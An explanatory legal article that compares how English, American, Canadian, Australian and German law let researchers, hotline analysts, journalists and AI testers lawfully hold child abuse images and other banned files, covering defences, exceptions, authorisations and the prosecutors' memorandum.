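# Who may lawfully hold banned digital files: exemptions for researchers, investigators, journalists and AI testers

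## What it means to ban a file, and how a law can let some people hold it

A possession offence is the crime of knowingly having something, such as a gun, drugs or stolen goods, whether or not the person has done harm with it or means to. Many countries have extended such offences to digital files, above all to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means images or video of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated images where the law covers them. Britain also punishes people who hold information useful to terrorists or manuals on abusing children. A banned file is any digital file whose possession is an offence.

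The latest British addition is a kind of AI model. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, including a program or electronic information. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever has the file can copy, run and alter the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model (the base) further on a chosen set of examples, which produces new weights that do one thing better. According to the British government's May 2026 factsheet on the Act, offenders fine-tune off-the-shelf image models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child.

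Some police officers, hotline staff, academics, journalists and firms that test AI models need to hold banned files in order to combat them. A legislature that wants this work to continue must let them hold what it forbids to everyone else. Lawmakers and prosecutors have five main ways to do this, which differ most in how early they protect the holder.

### Why lawmakers punish having a file

Prosecutors in England need only prove that the accused had custody or control of the images, so that they could access them, and knew that they possessed them. *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guide for prosecutors, takes this test from a 2018 appeal. The offence does not depend on what the accused did with the images or planned to do with them.

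The US Supreme Court's *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) sets out the reasons for punishing possession itself. Police had found four photographs in Clyde Osborne's home, and Osborne argued that the Constitution protected private possession, as the Court had held in 1969 for ordinary obscene material. The majority disagreed because Georgia, in the 1969 case, had wanted to protect the minds of viewers, whereas Ohio wanted to protect the children in the pictures. It reasoned that punishing holders would reduce the demand that pays for new abuse and encourage people to destroy images whose existence continues to hurt the victims. Because much of the trade had gone underground, Ohio could also reasonably conclude that pursuing only producers and distributors would not work. These reasons fit abuse images closely, but they fit a terrorist manual or an AI model less well because the main worry there is what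 the holder may do next.

In *Policing Possession*, Dubber (2001) argued that possession had become American police's favourite sweeping charge because it is so easy to detect and prove, even though simple possession is further from actual harm than any other stage of an offence. In New York State in 1998, police made 106,565 arrests for possession offences, and only 295 of those cases ended in a verdict by a judge or jury. These figures cover drugs, weapons and much else, so they do not measure prosecutions over files. But they suggest that a protection available only at trial may help few of the people arrested.

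Criminal law is supposed to punish people for what they do or fail to do, and having something is not obviously either, a problem Yaffe addresses in *In Defense of Criminal Possession*. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, possession counts as an act once the holder has known about the thing for long enough to get rid of it. On that view, the wrong is keeping the thing. Many of the protections for people who hold banned files reflect the same view, and are far more generous to someone who finds a file and hands it over than to someone who wants to keep it.

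### The people a ban catches by accident

Even handing a file over can be risky. Under English law on indecent images of children, copying or downloading an image counts as "making" one. A person who comes across an image by accident has a defence, but may then have to copy it knowingly to report it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the National Police Chiefs' Council, signed in November 2022, exists largely to reassure people in that position.

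American law goes further and requires some companies to keep the files. Under Title 18 of the US Code, an online provider that learns of apparent child pornography on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit, and then preserve the reported material securely. The same title makes possession a federal crime, so Congress had to protect providers from liability. It also barred charges against people who report images of themselves as children.

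AI testers cannot avoid banned files by being careful. Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it produce what it should not, so when a test succeeds, the tester has created a banned file. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a speaker presenting government amendments to the House of Lords warned that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing".

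### Five devices

An exception built into the offence takes certain conduct outside the crime. Ohio's law in the Osborne case banned possession "unless" the material served a scientific, medical, judicial or other proper purpose, and its list of permitted holders included a "person pursuing bona fide studies or research". Nobody grants permission under such a clause, so holders must judge for themselves whether it covers them. An exception can also help a ban survive in court. The Supreme Court doubted that Ohio's law was too broad, partly because of its exemptions.

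Under a purpose defence, holding the file still falls within the offence, but the accused can answer the charge by explaining why they held it. Several English possession offences allow a defence of "legitimate reason", which Parliament left undefined and the courts treat as a question of fact in each case. For information useful to terrorists, the defence is "reasonable excuse". Other defences don't depend on purpose. The US Code gives a federal defendant a defence only if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without keeping any.

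How useful a defence is depends on what the defendant must do to establish it. Australia's criminal code, quoted in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *A common law principle*, defines a legal burden as the burden of proving that something is so. An evidential burden only requires a party to point to evidence suggesting "a reasonable possibility" that it is so. Police Professional's *Reversing the burden of proof* illustrates the legal burden with the English offence of carrying a blade in public. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had the blade, and the defendant must then show, on the balance of probabilities, a good reason for having it.

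Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40% chance that a defendant held a file for research. If the defendant has the legal burden of proof on this point, the jury must convict, because the research explanation is more likely false than true. If the defendant has only an evidential burden, the prosecution must disprove the explanation beyond reasonable doubt, so the jury must acquit.

The word "prove" in a statute does not always settle which burden applies. In *Lambert*, a drug possession case, the House of Lords considered that a duty to prove ignorance of a bag's contents should count only as an evidential burden, though that view was not strictly part of the decision (Oxford University Press, *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases*). In 2004 it decided two appeals together, finding a legal burden in a drink-driving defence and an evidential one in a defence under the Terrorism Act 2000 (London Criminal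 Courts Solicitors' Association, note on *Attorney-General's Reference No.4 of 2002*, 2004). The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that the defendant must prove "legitimate reason" in the image offences.

An authorisation is permission that an official gives in advance to a named person or body, usually with conditions. Under the technology testing defence in sections 111 and 112 of the 2026 Act, the Secretary of State may authorise testers, attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw the permission. This authorisation also gives testers a defence if anyone later brings a charge, so the two devices can overlap.

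A prosecutors' memorandum is a published statement of when police and prosecutors will not pursue a case. It does not change the offence, and English law limits what prosecutors can promise. Diane Pretty asked the Director of Public Prosecutions to guarantee that her husband would not be prosecuted for helping her to die. The House of Lords held that the Director had no power to give immunity for a crime not yet committed, according to a later High Court judgment published by The National Archives. A defendant who relied on an assurance can ask the court to halt the case as an abuse of process, but only after the prosecution has begun. *Abuse of Process* (Hill, 2026) examines this remedy through case law going back to 1990.

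A law can give a named body immunity, which prevents a case from being brought against it. Section 2258D of Title 18 bars criminal charges and civil claims against NCMEC and its staff over their work on reports of abuse material, except in cases of intentional misconduct, malice or recklessness.

| Device | Who decides | When | Burden | If the holder guessed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in the offence | The holder at first, a court if the prosecutor disagrees | From the moment of the act | The prosecution in principle, though English magistrates' courts place it on the defendant | The full offence applies |
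| Purpose defence | Magistrates, or a jury | At trial, though prosecutors may weigh it before charging | The defendant, to prove the purpose or to raise evidence of it | Conviction |
| Authorisation | A minister or other official | Before the act | The applicant makes the case in advance | Acts outside the conditions lose protection, and a breach may be an offence in itself |
| Prosecutors' memorandum | Police and prosecutors | During the investigation and at charge | No formal burden, but the holder has to satisfy officials | The ordinary offence and its defences apply |
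| Immunity for a named body | The legislature | Before any charge | Little to show beyond being that body and doing the protected work | Serious misconduct reopens the way to a charge |

### A researcher finds a banned file in a dataset

A university researcher downloads several million web images to study how developers assemble training data for AI. Her software computes a hash of each image, a short digital fingerprint that lets a computer recognise known files without anyone viewing them, and flags one picture as CSAM. Until then, she has a defence to a charge of possession in England if she can prove that she had not seen the picture and had no cause to suspect what it was. She no longer has that defence once she knows about the flag, but she wants to keep a copy for a study of how such images get into datasets.

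If her research is genuine and her purpose proper, an exception like Ohio's would protect her from the outset because she would have committed no crime. Police might still seize her computer while they found that out. The word "proper" is also open to interpretation, so a prosecutor who thinks the study does not need the actual picture can charge her, and a court would then decide whether her purpose was proper.

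A researcher whose only protection is a defence based on her purpose has no assurance before trial. Police may arrest her, as they arrested two men at the University of Nottingham in 2008 over a terrorist manual downloaded for research. An English prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which an ordinary Crown Prosecutor can give. The case may end there if the prosecutor accepts her account. If it continues, she must prove that she had a legitimate reason. If she makes a fresh copy for the study, she also risks a charge of making, and a "legitimate reason" is no defence to that charge. In an American federal court, the defence for people who promptly destroy or report an image fails as soon as she decides to keep it.

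An authorisation would serve her best if she had one. Officials would have examined the study before she had the file, and police would have little ground for arresting her while she kept to the conditions. But she found the picture unexpectedly, and an authorisation granted later would not cover her possession of it now. The scheme would also have to fit her work. The British testing power concerns technology that someone may have built, or could use, to create prohibited material, and its natural meaning does not include the study of a dataset.

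Under the English memorandum, she is very unlikely to face prosecution if checking the data is part of her job and she promptly reports the picture to the police or to the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for such material. Until then, she should store it securely and copy no more than the report requires. Her position is weaker if she keeps the picture for the study, because copying under the memorandum is meant to lead to a report, and "unnecessary personal storage" is listed among the things that may prompt an investigation. In court, she would have to rely on the statutory defences.

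Immunity would protect the researcher from being charged at all, but it covers NCMEC and its staff, and she does not gain it by reporting the picture to them. They may examine the file as part of their work. Her own study would need another legal basis, or a method that does not require her to keep the picture.

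## Research as a legal reason for holding child abuse images

English courts accept that research can be a good reason for possessing child abuse images. But a researcher who downloads them usually commits a separate, more serious offence, to which research itself is not a defence. Canada's defence also covers downloading. Australia's depends on a minister's approval, and Germany's depends on the holder's job. The federal defence in the United States does not mention research.

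### The English offences and their defences

Section 1 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it a crime to take or make an indecent photograph of anyone under 18, to distribute or show one, to possess one with a view to distributing or showing it, or to advertise one. A photograph includes electronic data that a computer can turn into a picture. The section also covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs however they were made, including realistic AI-generated ones.

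Section 160 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* made simple possession an offence. A defendant has a defence if they prove any one of three things: that they had a legitimate reason for having the image; that they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect it was indecent; or that someone sent it to them unrequested and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Only some of the older offences allow any of these defences.

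| Offence | Legitimate reason | Not seen, no cause to suspect | Unrequested, not kept too long | Section 1B exception (mainly crime and security work) | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking an image | No | No | No | No | 10 years |
| Making an image | No | No | No | Yes | 10 years |
| Distributing or showing | Yes | Yes | No | No | 10 years |
| Possessing with a view to distributing or showing | Yes | Yes | No | No | 10 years |
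| Advertising | No | No | No | No | 10 years |
| Simple possession (section 160) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 years |

(Separate rules cover pictures of a spouse or partner aged 16 or 17.)

The missing defence for making matters to researchers because the word covers more than creating a new picture. Parliament added "or to make" to section 1 from February 1995, in the amendments that also brought in pseudo-photographs. In *Bowden* (1999), the Court of Appeal applied the new words to a man who had downloaded and printed images, reasoning that downloading causes a file to exist. Gillespie, in *The Fault Requirement of Indecent Photographs of Children*, accepts that this is technically correct but points out that the picture is not new, and that a folder of downloads looks more like a photo album. Later decisions went further, and the Crown Prosecution Service now tells prosecutors that a person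 can make an image by opening an email attachment, displaying a picture from a website on a screen or watching a live stream.

Suppose a criminologist receives a memory stick of abuse images from a colleague who is leaving the field. She possesses the images, and can try to prove a legitimate reason. If she opens one, it appears on her screen, and she has made an image if the courts apply their reasoning about web pages and attachments to a memory stick. The legitimate reason defence does not cover making an image. If she emails a copy to a co-author, she distributes it, and can again rely on a legitimate reason. A co-author who opens the attachment knowing what it contains makes an image, and cannot use the defence. The defence therefore fits digital files much less well than printed photographs, which a person can look at without creating anything.

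Prosecutors therefore have a good deal of control over whether a researcher can plead research, because the same download can be charged either as possession under section 160 or as making an image. The Crown Prosecution Service describes the use of section 160 as "increasingly rare". It reserves that charge for clear cases, such as printed pictures or images saved in a plainly labelled file, and otherwise recommends the making charge because it is broader and carries a higher maximum sentence. This policy is not aimed at researchers, but it means that prosecutors seldom use the offence that has a research defence.

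### The exception for fighting crime

Police officers who copied a suspect's hard drive had the same difficulty. Section 46 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* dealt with this by adding section 1B to the 1978 Act. A person who makes an image is not guilty if they prove that they needed to make it to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. Separate paragraphs protected members of the Security Service and of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, who needed to make an image for their work.

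Parliament has since added the Secret Intelligence Service and, from October 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom, but the list has never included universities. The Ofcom paragraph also covers people Ofcom engages and anyone assisting its online safety work. It is easier to satisfy because the defendant has to prove only that they made the image for the purposes of that work, not that they needed to make it.

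An academic might be able to use section 1B, because its paragraph about crime applies to any defendant who can prove necessity. The paragraphs on the intelligence agencies and Ofcom apply only to people with a particular connection to those bodies. The Crown Prosecution Service summarises the section as a defence for people working in the criminal justice system, the security services or GCHQ, which is narrower than the wording of the crime paragraph. An engineer building software to recognise new abuse images could argue that she had to download examples to detect crime. She would carry the full burden of proof, and a court might decide that she could have worked with the police instead. A historian of censorship could hardly make that argument.

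The "legitimate reason" defence covers possessing the images but not making them. A researcher who makes an image by downloading it can generally rely only on the section 1B exception for crime prevention, though an academic working for Ofcom has a separate route. The exception is open to more people than prosecutors' guidance suggests. A memorandum between police and prosecutors explains how they apply it, mainly to people who find and report images. The exception excuses only the making, so the researcher would still need a legitimate reason for possessing the images afterwards.

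### The lecturer who said he was doing research

In May 1999, after a four-day trial, a magistrate in Bristol found Anthony Atkins, a former English literature lecturer at Bristol University, guilty on ten counts of possessing indecent images of children. Atkins said he had been doing research. The magistrate rejected this, ordered him to pay £3,350 in fines and costs, and put him on the sex offenders register, as Smith reported in *Child porn lecturer fined* (1999).

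The rule that a legitimate reason is a question of fact comes from Lord Justice Simon Brown's judgment in Atkins's appeal to the High Court. The judge said that when a defendant claims research as the reason, the central question is whether they are "essentially a person of unhealthy interests" or "a genuine researcher with no alternative" to having the material. Index on Censorship's *Free Speech & The Law Child Protection* (2020), a guide for artists and journalists, quotes this passage and concludes that the defence applies only in very restricted circumstances and that courts should treat it with scepticism.

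The test requires a researcher to be sincere and to have no alternative to holding the images. A sociologist might be sincere yet able to answer her question from interviews or court records. The judge contrasted people of unhealthy interests with genuine researchers who have no alternative, and the sociologist fits neither description. A magistrate could still accept her reason, because the issue is one of fact, but she would be unwise to count on it. Believing that her work was legitimate research would not be enough either, since Gillespie reads the case as making the defendant's own belief irrelevant.

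Atkins won part of his appeal, for a reason unconnected with research. His browser had saved some images in a cache, a store of recently viewed pages, and he did not know the cache existed. The court quashed the conviction over those images. According to the case digest *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the court compared him to someone who owns a bag containing a gun but does not know about the bag.

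The court also had to decide what counted as "making" an image. Simon Brown called it "an offence to which no defence whatever is available", as it was in 2000, and refused to extend it to copies that a computer makes without the user's knowledge. He reasoned that if it covered those copies, the same facts would prove both possession and the more serious offence of making. He accepted that deliberate copying does count, because *Bowden* bound him. The leading authority for treating research as a legitimate reason therefore also counts against a researcher who knowingly saves a file.

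A good motive does not guarantee success even where the defence of legitimate reason is available. In February 2018 a woman received a video of a young girl being abused. She forwarded it to her sister, who was a senior police officer, and to sixteen other people, with a message saying she hoped the man responsible would get life in prison. Prosecutors did not suggest that she had any sexual interest in the video, and she told the jury that she had wanted to alert people and get something done. The jury convicted her of distributing an indecent image, and the judge gave her a community order with 100 hours of unpaid work. She had to prove her legitimate reason on the balance of probabilities, and the Court of Appeal refused her permission to challenge the verdict (*William & Ors v R*, 2021). A researcher in her position would have to justify what they did with the file as well as their concern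 about the subject.

She could not avoid liability by arguing that the images were not indecent when held by a researcher. In *Smethurst* (2001), a man who had downloaded pictures of girls said that they were artistic and that he had no sexual motive. The Court of Appeal held that indecency depends on the photograph, not on anyone's purpose, and that the offence was compatible with the right to freedom of expression.

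A conviction would probably end an academic career in this field. The researcher would have to register with the police as a sex offender and would be barred from working with children, although they could make representations against the bar. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that the public interest will usually require prosecuting an adult, so the need for official consent to prosecute is unlikely to stop a case that the evidence supports.

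### How four other countries treat researchers

Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code provides one defence to all its offences involving child abuse material, including making, distributing, possessing and accessing it. The act must have a "legitimate purpose" related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art, and must not pose an "undue risk of harm" to anyone under 18. Once the defendant points to evidence for the defence, the prosecution must disprove at least one part of it beyond reasonable doubt.

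The Supreme Court of Canada explained the defence in *R v Katigbak* (2011). Police had found several hundred images and videos that Katigbak had collected over some years. He said they were material for an art exhibition about child exploitation from the children's perspective. The trial judge acquitted him, Ontario's Court of Appeal replaced the acquittal with a conviction, and the Supreme Court set aside the conviction and ordered a new trial.

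Under the Supreme Court's test, the defendant must have honestly had one of the listed kinds of purpose. A reasonable person must also see a connection between the defendant's actions and that purpose, and between the purpose and the science, art or other activity that the defendant invokes. Someone who sincerely plans a study but collects far more than it could use would fail this second part. "Undue risk" means a significant risk of harm that a court can establish objectively, so moral disapproval is not enough. The risk requirement makes a researcher's precautions relevant in a way that the English wording does not. Two people with the same honest project could receive different verdicts because one encrypted the files and the other left them on a shared computer.

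Australia's federal Criminal Code leaves the decision about research to a minister rather than the court. Under section 474.24, a person is not criminally responsible for conduct that is of "public benefit" and goes no further than that benefit requires. Public benefit covers only law enforcement, monitoring or investigating breaches of the law, the administration of justice, and scientific, medical or educational research "approved by the Minister in writing". Motive is expressly irrelevant. The defendant need only point to evidence that the conduct qualifies, and for a researcher the obvious evidence is the minister's written approval.

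Australian courts therefore do not need to make the inquiry into character that Simon Brown thought central. If Atkins had faced this law, the court would first have had to establish whether he had an approval, and he could have known the answer before he went online. But a sound study without an approval has no protection under the research heading. Someone who comes across a banned file during other work would have to rely on the headings for law enforcement and justice, which may cover reporting the file but hardly cover studying it.

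In Germany, the exemption depends on the holder's role. Section 184b of the Criminal Code exempts acts that serve exclusively to fulfil state tasks, tasks under an agreement with a competent public authority, or "official or professional duties". Because of the word "exclusively", a defendant with mixed motives is not exempt, whereas the English test leaves that case unclear. A university researcher would have to show that her post required her to handle the images, or obtain an agreement with an authority.

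Jörg Tauss, a member of the German federal parliament who worked on media policy for the Social Democrats, tested the limits of an earlier version of the exemption, which covered only official and professional duties. When investigators found abuse images in his possession in 2009, he said that he had been looking into how such material circulated as part of his work as a legislator. But a legislator may have good reason to learn about a crime without having a duty to collect evidence of it personally. The regional court in Karlsruhe rejected his defence, convicted him in May 2010 and gave him a suspended sentence of fifteen months. The Federal Court of Justice rejected his appeal later that year.

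In the United States, the federal defence for people who have fewer than three images requires them to promptly destroy or report the images, so it does not protect a researcher who wants to keep one. It also covers only possession and accessing images with intent to view them. Someone who knowingly downloads an image can be charged with receiving it, which the defence does not cover and which carries a minimum sentence of five years. English law has the same gap, and American law has no general exception for research to fill it. Claims of journalism have also failed. A federal judge barred the radio reporter Larry Matthews from raising his reporting as a defence.

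### The case for a broad research defence

A supporter of a broader defence might argue that research on abuse images protects children, that some of this research requires the images, and that courts can tell a researcher from someone pretending to be one. If all three claims are true, a court should be able to acquit a genuine researcher whichever offence the prosecutor chooses.

The claim that research can protect children is the easiest of these to accept. British police keep a Child Abuse Image Database, which stores hashes and gradings of known images. Once three forces have independently given an image the same grade, an officer who finds another copy can rely on that grade without looking at the image. The people who handled the files have spared others from handling them and sped up investigations. Researchers who improve such tools, or who work out how images spread, could do similar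 good.

A defence for research in general would also protect work that helps no child. A study of the images as a literary or visual genre may be real scholarship, but it harms the people in the pictures, since on the Crown Prosecution Service's view any viewing that is not strictly necessary "compounds the original offending". The benefit to children therefore supports a defence for research that is likely to protect them. It gives much less support to Canada's longer list of accepted purposes, which includes art and education. Canada relies on its "undue risk" requirement to exclude harmful projects. That requirement is better at excluding careless storage than pointless studies, because it concerns the danger an act creates and not the value of what anyone learns from it.

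Whether researchers need the files depends on the study. They can use hashes to find known images in a dataset, but a slightly altered copy may have a different hash, and a new image has none on record. Testing whether software recognises new images requires running it on real ones at some point.

By contrast, people in the criminal courts view the images surprisingly little. Prosecutors decide on charges from written descriptions, and under the guidance judges are expected to sentence from them too. Defence experts who need to examine the images normally do so on police premises. If a judge can send someone to prison without seeing the images, a researcher should be able to explain why she needs to see them. The comparison is imperfect, because the courts can rely on descriptions only after a police officer or a computer has examined the files. But it suggests that many projects could use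 the results of someone else's examination, or take place where the files are already held. Simon Brown's phrase "no alternative" is a sensible limit if courts apply it to the particular study, although it also means that researchers may have less protection as other methods improve.

The claim that courts can spot pretence is the least secure, although they do have useful evidence. Gillespie, arguing for a different reform that would make motive relevant to indecency, notes that search terms, web addresses and the size of a collection can reveal why someone had it. A defendant's conduct can also undermine their explanation. In a 2019 appeal published by The National Archives, a woman said that she had forwarded an abuse video as a concerned parent. Prosecutors replied that she had sent it to three people without any warning message and had never reported it to the police. A researcher can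 usually offer better evidence than she did, such as a research plan or ethics committee approval that predates the first download.

English obscenity law has a "public good" defence for publications that serve science, literature, art or learning, and it allows experts to give evidence on a work's merits, as Ormerod and Laird explain in *Obscene communication and publication offences* (2021). A similar rule on expert evidence in cases about child abuse images would let specialists tell a jury whether a study made sense and whether it needed the images.

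People who kept no records cannot produce this evidence, however honest they were, and credentials are a poor substitute. Atkins had been a university lecturer, and Tauss was a legislator with an interest in media policy. A dishonest academic can write a research plan as well as an honest one. Three Canadian courts considered Katigbak's account of his exhibition and reached three different results, partly because they disagreed about the law. A few reported cases cannot show how often courts convict real researchers or acquit false ones. They do show that even a researcher who is eventually acquitted may first be arrested and wait a long time for the outcome.

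For planned research, prior approval, as in Australia, is better than relying on a defence in court. An official can question the applicant, ask for changes and refuse a study that does not need the files before anyone downloads anything. A minister may be too cautious or may favour established institutions, so applicants would need a way to challenge a refusal. But these are ordinary administrative problems, and a refusal harms a researcher much less than a prosecution. The law should still provide a defence for people who encounter a file unexpectedly.

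These objections to a broad defence do not justify England's distinction between keeping and downloading. English courts already judge claims of research when the charge is possession, and they would need the same evidence and scepticism if the charge were making. The best argument for treating downloaders more strictly is that downloading may feed demand for new images, while merely finding a file does not. However, the sentencing guideline that Gillespie cites treats downloading as equivalent to possession. If the two are equally serious at sentencing, it is hard to see why research should be a possible defence to possession but not to downloading.

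## The Internet Watch Foundation and the prosecutors' memorandum

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, routinely download child abuse images in their work. Parliament has not given them the kind of immunity Congress gave NCMEC, so an analyst charged with making an image would have to rely on the section 1B exception. The memorandum between police and prosecutors makes such a charge very unlikely.

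The memorandum works well for the IWF and for companies that find images on their own systems, but it offers much less to an academic who goes looking for images. It also gives weaker legal protection than the statutes that cover similar bodies in the United States.

### How a charity came to hold the images

In August 1996 the Metropolitan Police sent British internet providers a list of newsgroups (early online discussion boards) that it believed carried illegal images. The industry set up the IWF that autumn to take reports from the public and tell providers what to remove. Internet providers, mobile phone networks and makers of software and hardware still fund it.

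Analysts have to look at a picture to check a report about it. After the *Bowden* ruling on downloading, an analyst who did this committed an offence and had no statutory defence until the section 1B exception took effect in 2004. Police and prosecutors issued the first version of their memorandum that year. The current version dates from November 2022.

The IWF now does more than answer reports. Its analysts have searched for images themselves since 2014, and they also grade images that the police have collected. The IWF is the only organisation outside law enforcement with access to the government's Child Abuse Image Database, and it has graded more than two million images from it, according to Ofcom (2026).

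Under the memorandum, the IWF may also keep a set of images for up to two years, although the parties can review that period. It can use the images to train staff at internet companies who deal with abuse material, to grade and hash images from the police database, and to train classifiers, programs that learn from examples to recognise images nobody has recorded before.

The two-year limit affects these uses differently. A hash remains useful after the IWF deletes the picture, and so does a classifier trained on it. But an engineer who wants to know whether this year's classifier is better than one from three years ago should test both on the same images, which the IWF may no longer have. She would then need the police to have kept copies.

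In November 2025 the IWF signed an agreement with Ofcom on how it can help the regulator enforce the Online Safety Act. The agreement may have strengthened the IWF's legal position, because an analyst gathering evidence for an Ofcom investigation could probably rely on the Ofcom paragraph of section 1B, which is easier to satisfy. That paragraph would not cover the rest of the hotline's work.

### What police and prosecutors look for

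The Crown Prosecution Service's memorandum with the National Police Chiefs' Council is aimed at people who manage, operate or use electronic communications services professionally. It covers employees who contact the authorities themselves and those who pass an image to a colleague to report.

English prosecutors normally bring a case only if they have enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction and prosecution is in the public interest. The memorandum affects both decisions. If someone made an image in the course of legitimate work, for the right reasons, and reported it in good time, prosecutors will accept that section 1B applies and that the evidence is therefore insufficient. If section 1B does not apply but the person was acting as a legitimate professional, prosecutors may decide that a case would not be in the public interest.

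They consider five main factors:

- **Role or duty.** The person must have needed to respond to a complaint, investigate misuse of a computer system or "otherwise access particular data".
- **Speed of the report.** The person must have intended a report from the start, and must have a reasonable explanation for any delay. A report to the IWF counts as a report to the authorities.
- **Storage.** Restricting access to the image and keeping it secure count in the person's favour.
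- **Number of copies.** The person should make no more than the task requires. Someone reporting a picture on a website does not need to examine the rest of the site.
- **Reasonable conduct.** Prosecution is likely if the person deliberately flouted safeguards or posed as an investigator as cover for abuse.

Police and prosecutors expect large organisations to have formal procedures. A small firm may not need written rules, but its staff must be able to show what they did and why. Employees answer only for their own actions and good faith, so an honest employee should not lose this protection because of a colleague's misconduct.

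The memorandum also warns volunteers that anyone who seeks out or investigates abuse images without a legitimate duty to do so "will be liable to prosecution", and the signatories call vigilantism unhelpful as well as unnecessary. The warning covers sincere people as well as abusers with a cover story. For example, it covers a retired engineer who spends his evenings finding abuse sites and promptly reports every address to the police, because he has no duty to look. Police have some reason to be strict with him, since an abuser could send in the same reports to disguise a private collection.

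Organisations that regularly handle these images can ask for approval in advance. Officers acting for a chief officer or the National Crime Agency, which leads British policing of serious and organised crime, can issue a written authority for particular work. The authority can name people, departments or whole organisations. Its purpose must be to prevent, detect or investigate offences involving the images, to stop someone committing them, or to preserve evidence. If the holder keeps to the conditions, the police will not open a criminal investigation. This is the strongest protection in the memorandum, because an investigation damages most people even if it never leads to a charge.

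### Two people who download an image

Suppose a user of a photo-sharing site reports a picture, and an employee on the company's abuse team opens it. She saves one copy, along with the account's log files, in a folder that only her team can open. Her supervisor checks the picture and reports it to the IWF that afternoon.

Both women have made an image, and the employee may have committed the separate offence of showing one to someone else. But answering complaints is her job, the report took only a few hours and one copy was enough. The memorandum also allows professionals to preserve logs, mailboxes and even a copy of a whole disk if that is a reasonable way to secure evidence. Prosecutors would have no reason to charge either woman, as long as the company's records support their account.

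The employee would be in a weaker position if she took the picture home on her laptop to finish the paperwork. She would also be at risk if she searched other companies' sites for the same user, because her duty concerns her own employer's service. For a minor lapse, officers might only advise her on future conduct. If she ignored the advice and the problem arose again, prosecutors would take that into account.

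Suppose a criminologist wants to find out how abuse forums persuade new members to post images. Her university's ethics committee approves the project. She joins two forums, saves 300 pictures and the surrounding conversations to an encrypted drive, and plans to publish her results in two years.

Her storage may be more secure than the company's, but almost every other factor counts against her. Nobody has complained to her about an image, and she does not run the forums. She could argue that her research post requires her to "otherwise access particular data", but she chose the research question that made the data necessary. She has collected hundreds of images, whereas under the memorandum people should copy as few as possible. And she intends to publish a study, while the memorandum is based on the assumption that anyone with a proper purpose intends to report what they find.

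The criminologist could send the police everything she finds each week. That would help with the reporting factor, but she would still lack a recognised duty to search, like the retired engineer. Reporting the images also would not justify keeping them. The company's employee has little further use for an image once she has reported it and preserved the evidence, but the criminologist would only be starting her analysis. The memorandum fits her badly because it treats an image as something to pass on to the authorities, and research usually requires keeping it.

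The criminologist's best option would be a written authority. The memorandum does not restrict these authorities to companies and hotlines, so a police force could name a university department in one. She might persuade the police that understanding recruitment would help prevent crime. But the memorandum sets no criteria for choosing between applicants, no deadline and no right of appeal, so a researcher whom the police turn down has little basis for challenging the refusal.

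### What the promise is worth in court

If a case came to trial despite the memorandum, the court would apply section 1B as it stands. Because of Diane Pretty's case, the memorandum could not promise immunity. It states instead that a prosecution is "highly unlikely" to be in the public interest if someone's handling of an image meets its tests.

The memorandum's reassurance is stronger for these offences than it would be for most crimes, because the Director must consent to any prosecution. A private prosecutor who disagreed with the memorandum could not take the IWF to court without that consent.

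Prosecutors themselves might go back on what they had said. The defendant could then ask the court to halt the case as an abuse of process, which it can do if it would be unfair to try the defendant at all, even if the trial itself would be fair. In *R v Croydon Justices, ex parte Dean* (1993), police had told a 17-year-old who helped to destroy evidence after a killing that he would be a witness and would not be prosecuted. Prosecutors charged him after he had cooperated for several weeks. The High Court stopped the case, even though the police had acted in good faith and the decision to prosecute belonged to the Crown Prosecution Service. The ruling helps anyone who holds a written authority, because the police or the National Crime Agency issue those, not prosecutors.

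The Court of Appeal set out a stricter test in *R v Abu Hamza* (2006). Police seized recordings of the preacher Abu Hamza's sermons and a terrorist encyclopaedia from him in 1999, and later returned them. When he was charged over them several years afterwards, he argued that their return had led him to believe he would not be prosecuted. The court rejected this, holding that a prosecution is unlikely to be an abuse of process unless those in charge of the case have stated unequivocally that the defendant will not be prosecuted, and the defendant has relied on that statement to their detriment. Even then, new facts may justify going ahead. Anyone who gets a banned file back from the police would therefore be safer with written confirmation that they may keep it.

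An official assurance can stop a prosecution even if it was given by mistake. In 2007 officials sent John Downey a letter wrongly indicating that the police were not looking for him. He later travelled to Britain, where police arrested him, and he was charged with the 1982 Hyde Park bombing, which killed four soldiers. In 2014 a judge at the Old Bailey halted the case.

Dean and Downey had received assurances about things they had already done, whereas people who rely on the memorandum need protection for images they have yet to download. The closest case is *Postermobile v Brent London Borough Council* (1997), in which council officers told an advertising company that it did not need planning consent for some temporary hoardings. The council then prosecuted the company for putting them up without consent. The High Court treated the prosecution as an abuse, because people should be able to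 rely on what responsible officials tell them. The same reasoning applies to child abuse images, though a court might be less forgiving about them than about hoardings.

Under these cases, an organisation with a written authority has a good argument that prosecuting it would be an abuse of process. The people who would investigate it gave it a specific assurance, and it relied on that assurance to do things that could otherwise be crimes. A prosecutor might reply that Pretty's case rules out permission for future offences, but Pretty wanted a court to make the Director give a promise. A court hearing an abuse argument decides whether it is fair to break a promise that officials have already given.

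The photo company's employee has a weaker abuse-of-process argument if she can cite only the general memorandum. It is addressed to everyone, and under it each case depends on its own facts, so it is hard to call it an unequivocal promise to her. She would do better to rely on section 1B and use the memorandum to show that she had followed accepted practice. The criminologist could hardly claim a broken promise, because the memorandum includes a warning that people without a relevant duty should not search.

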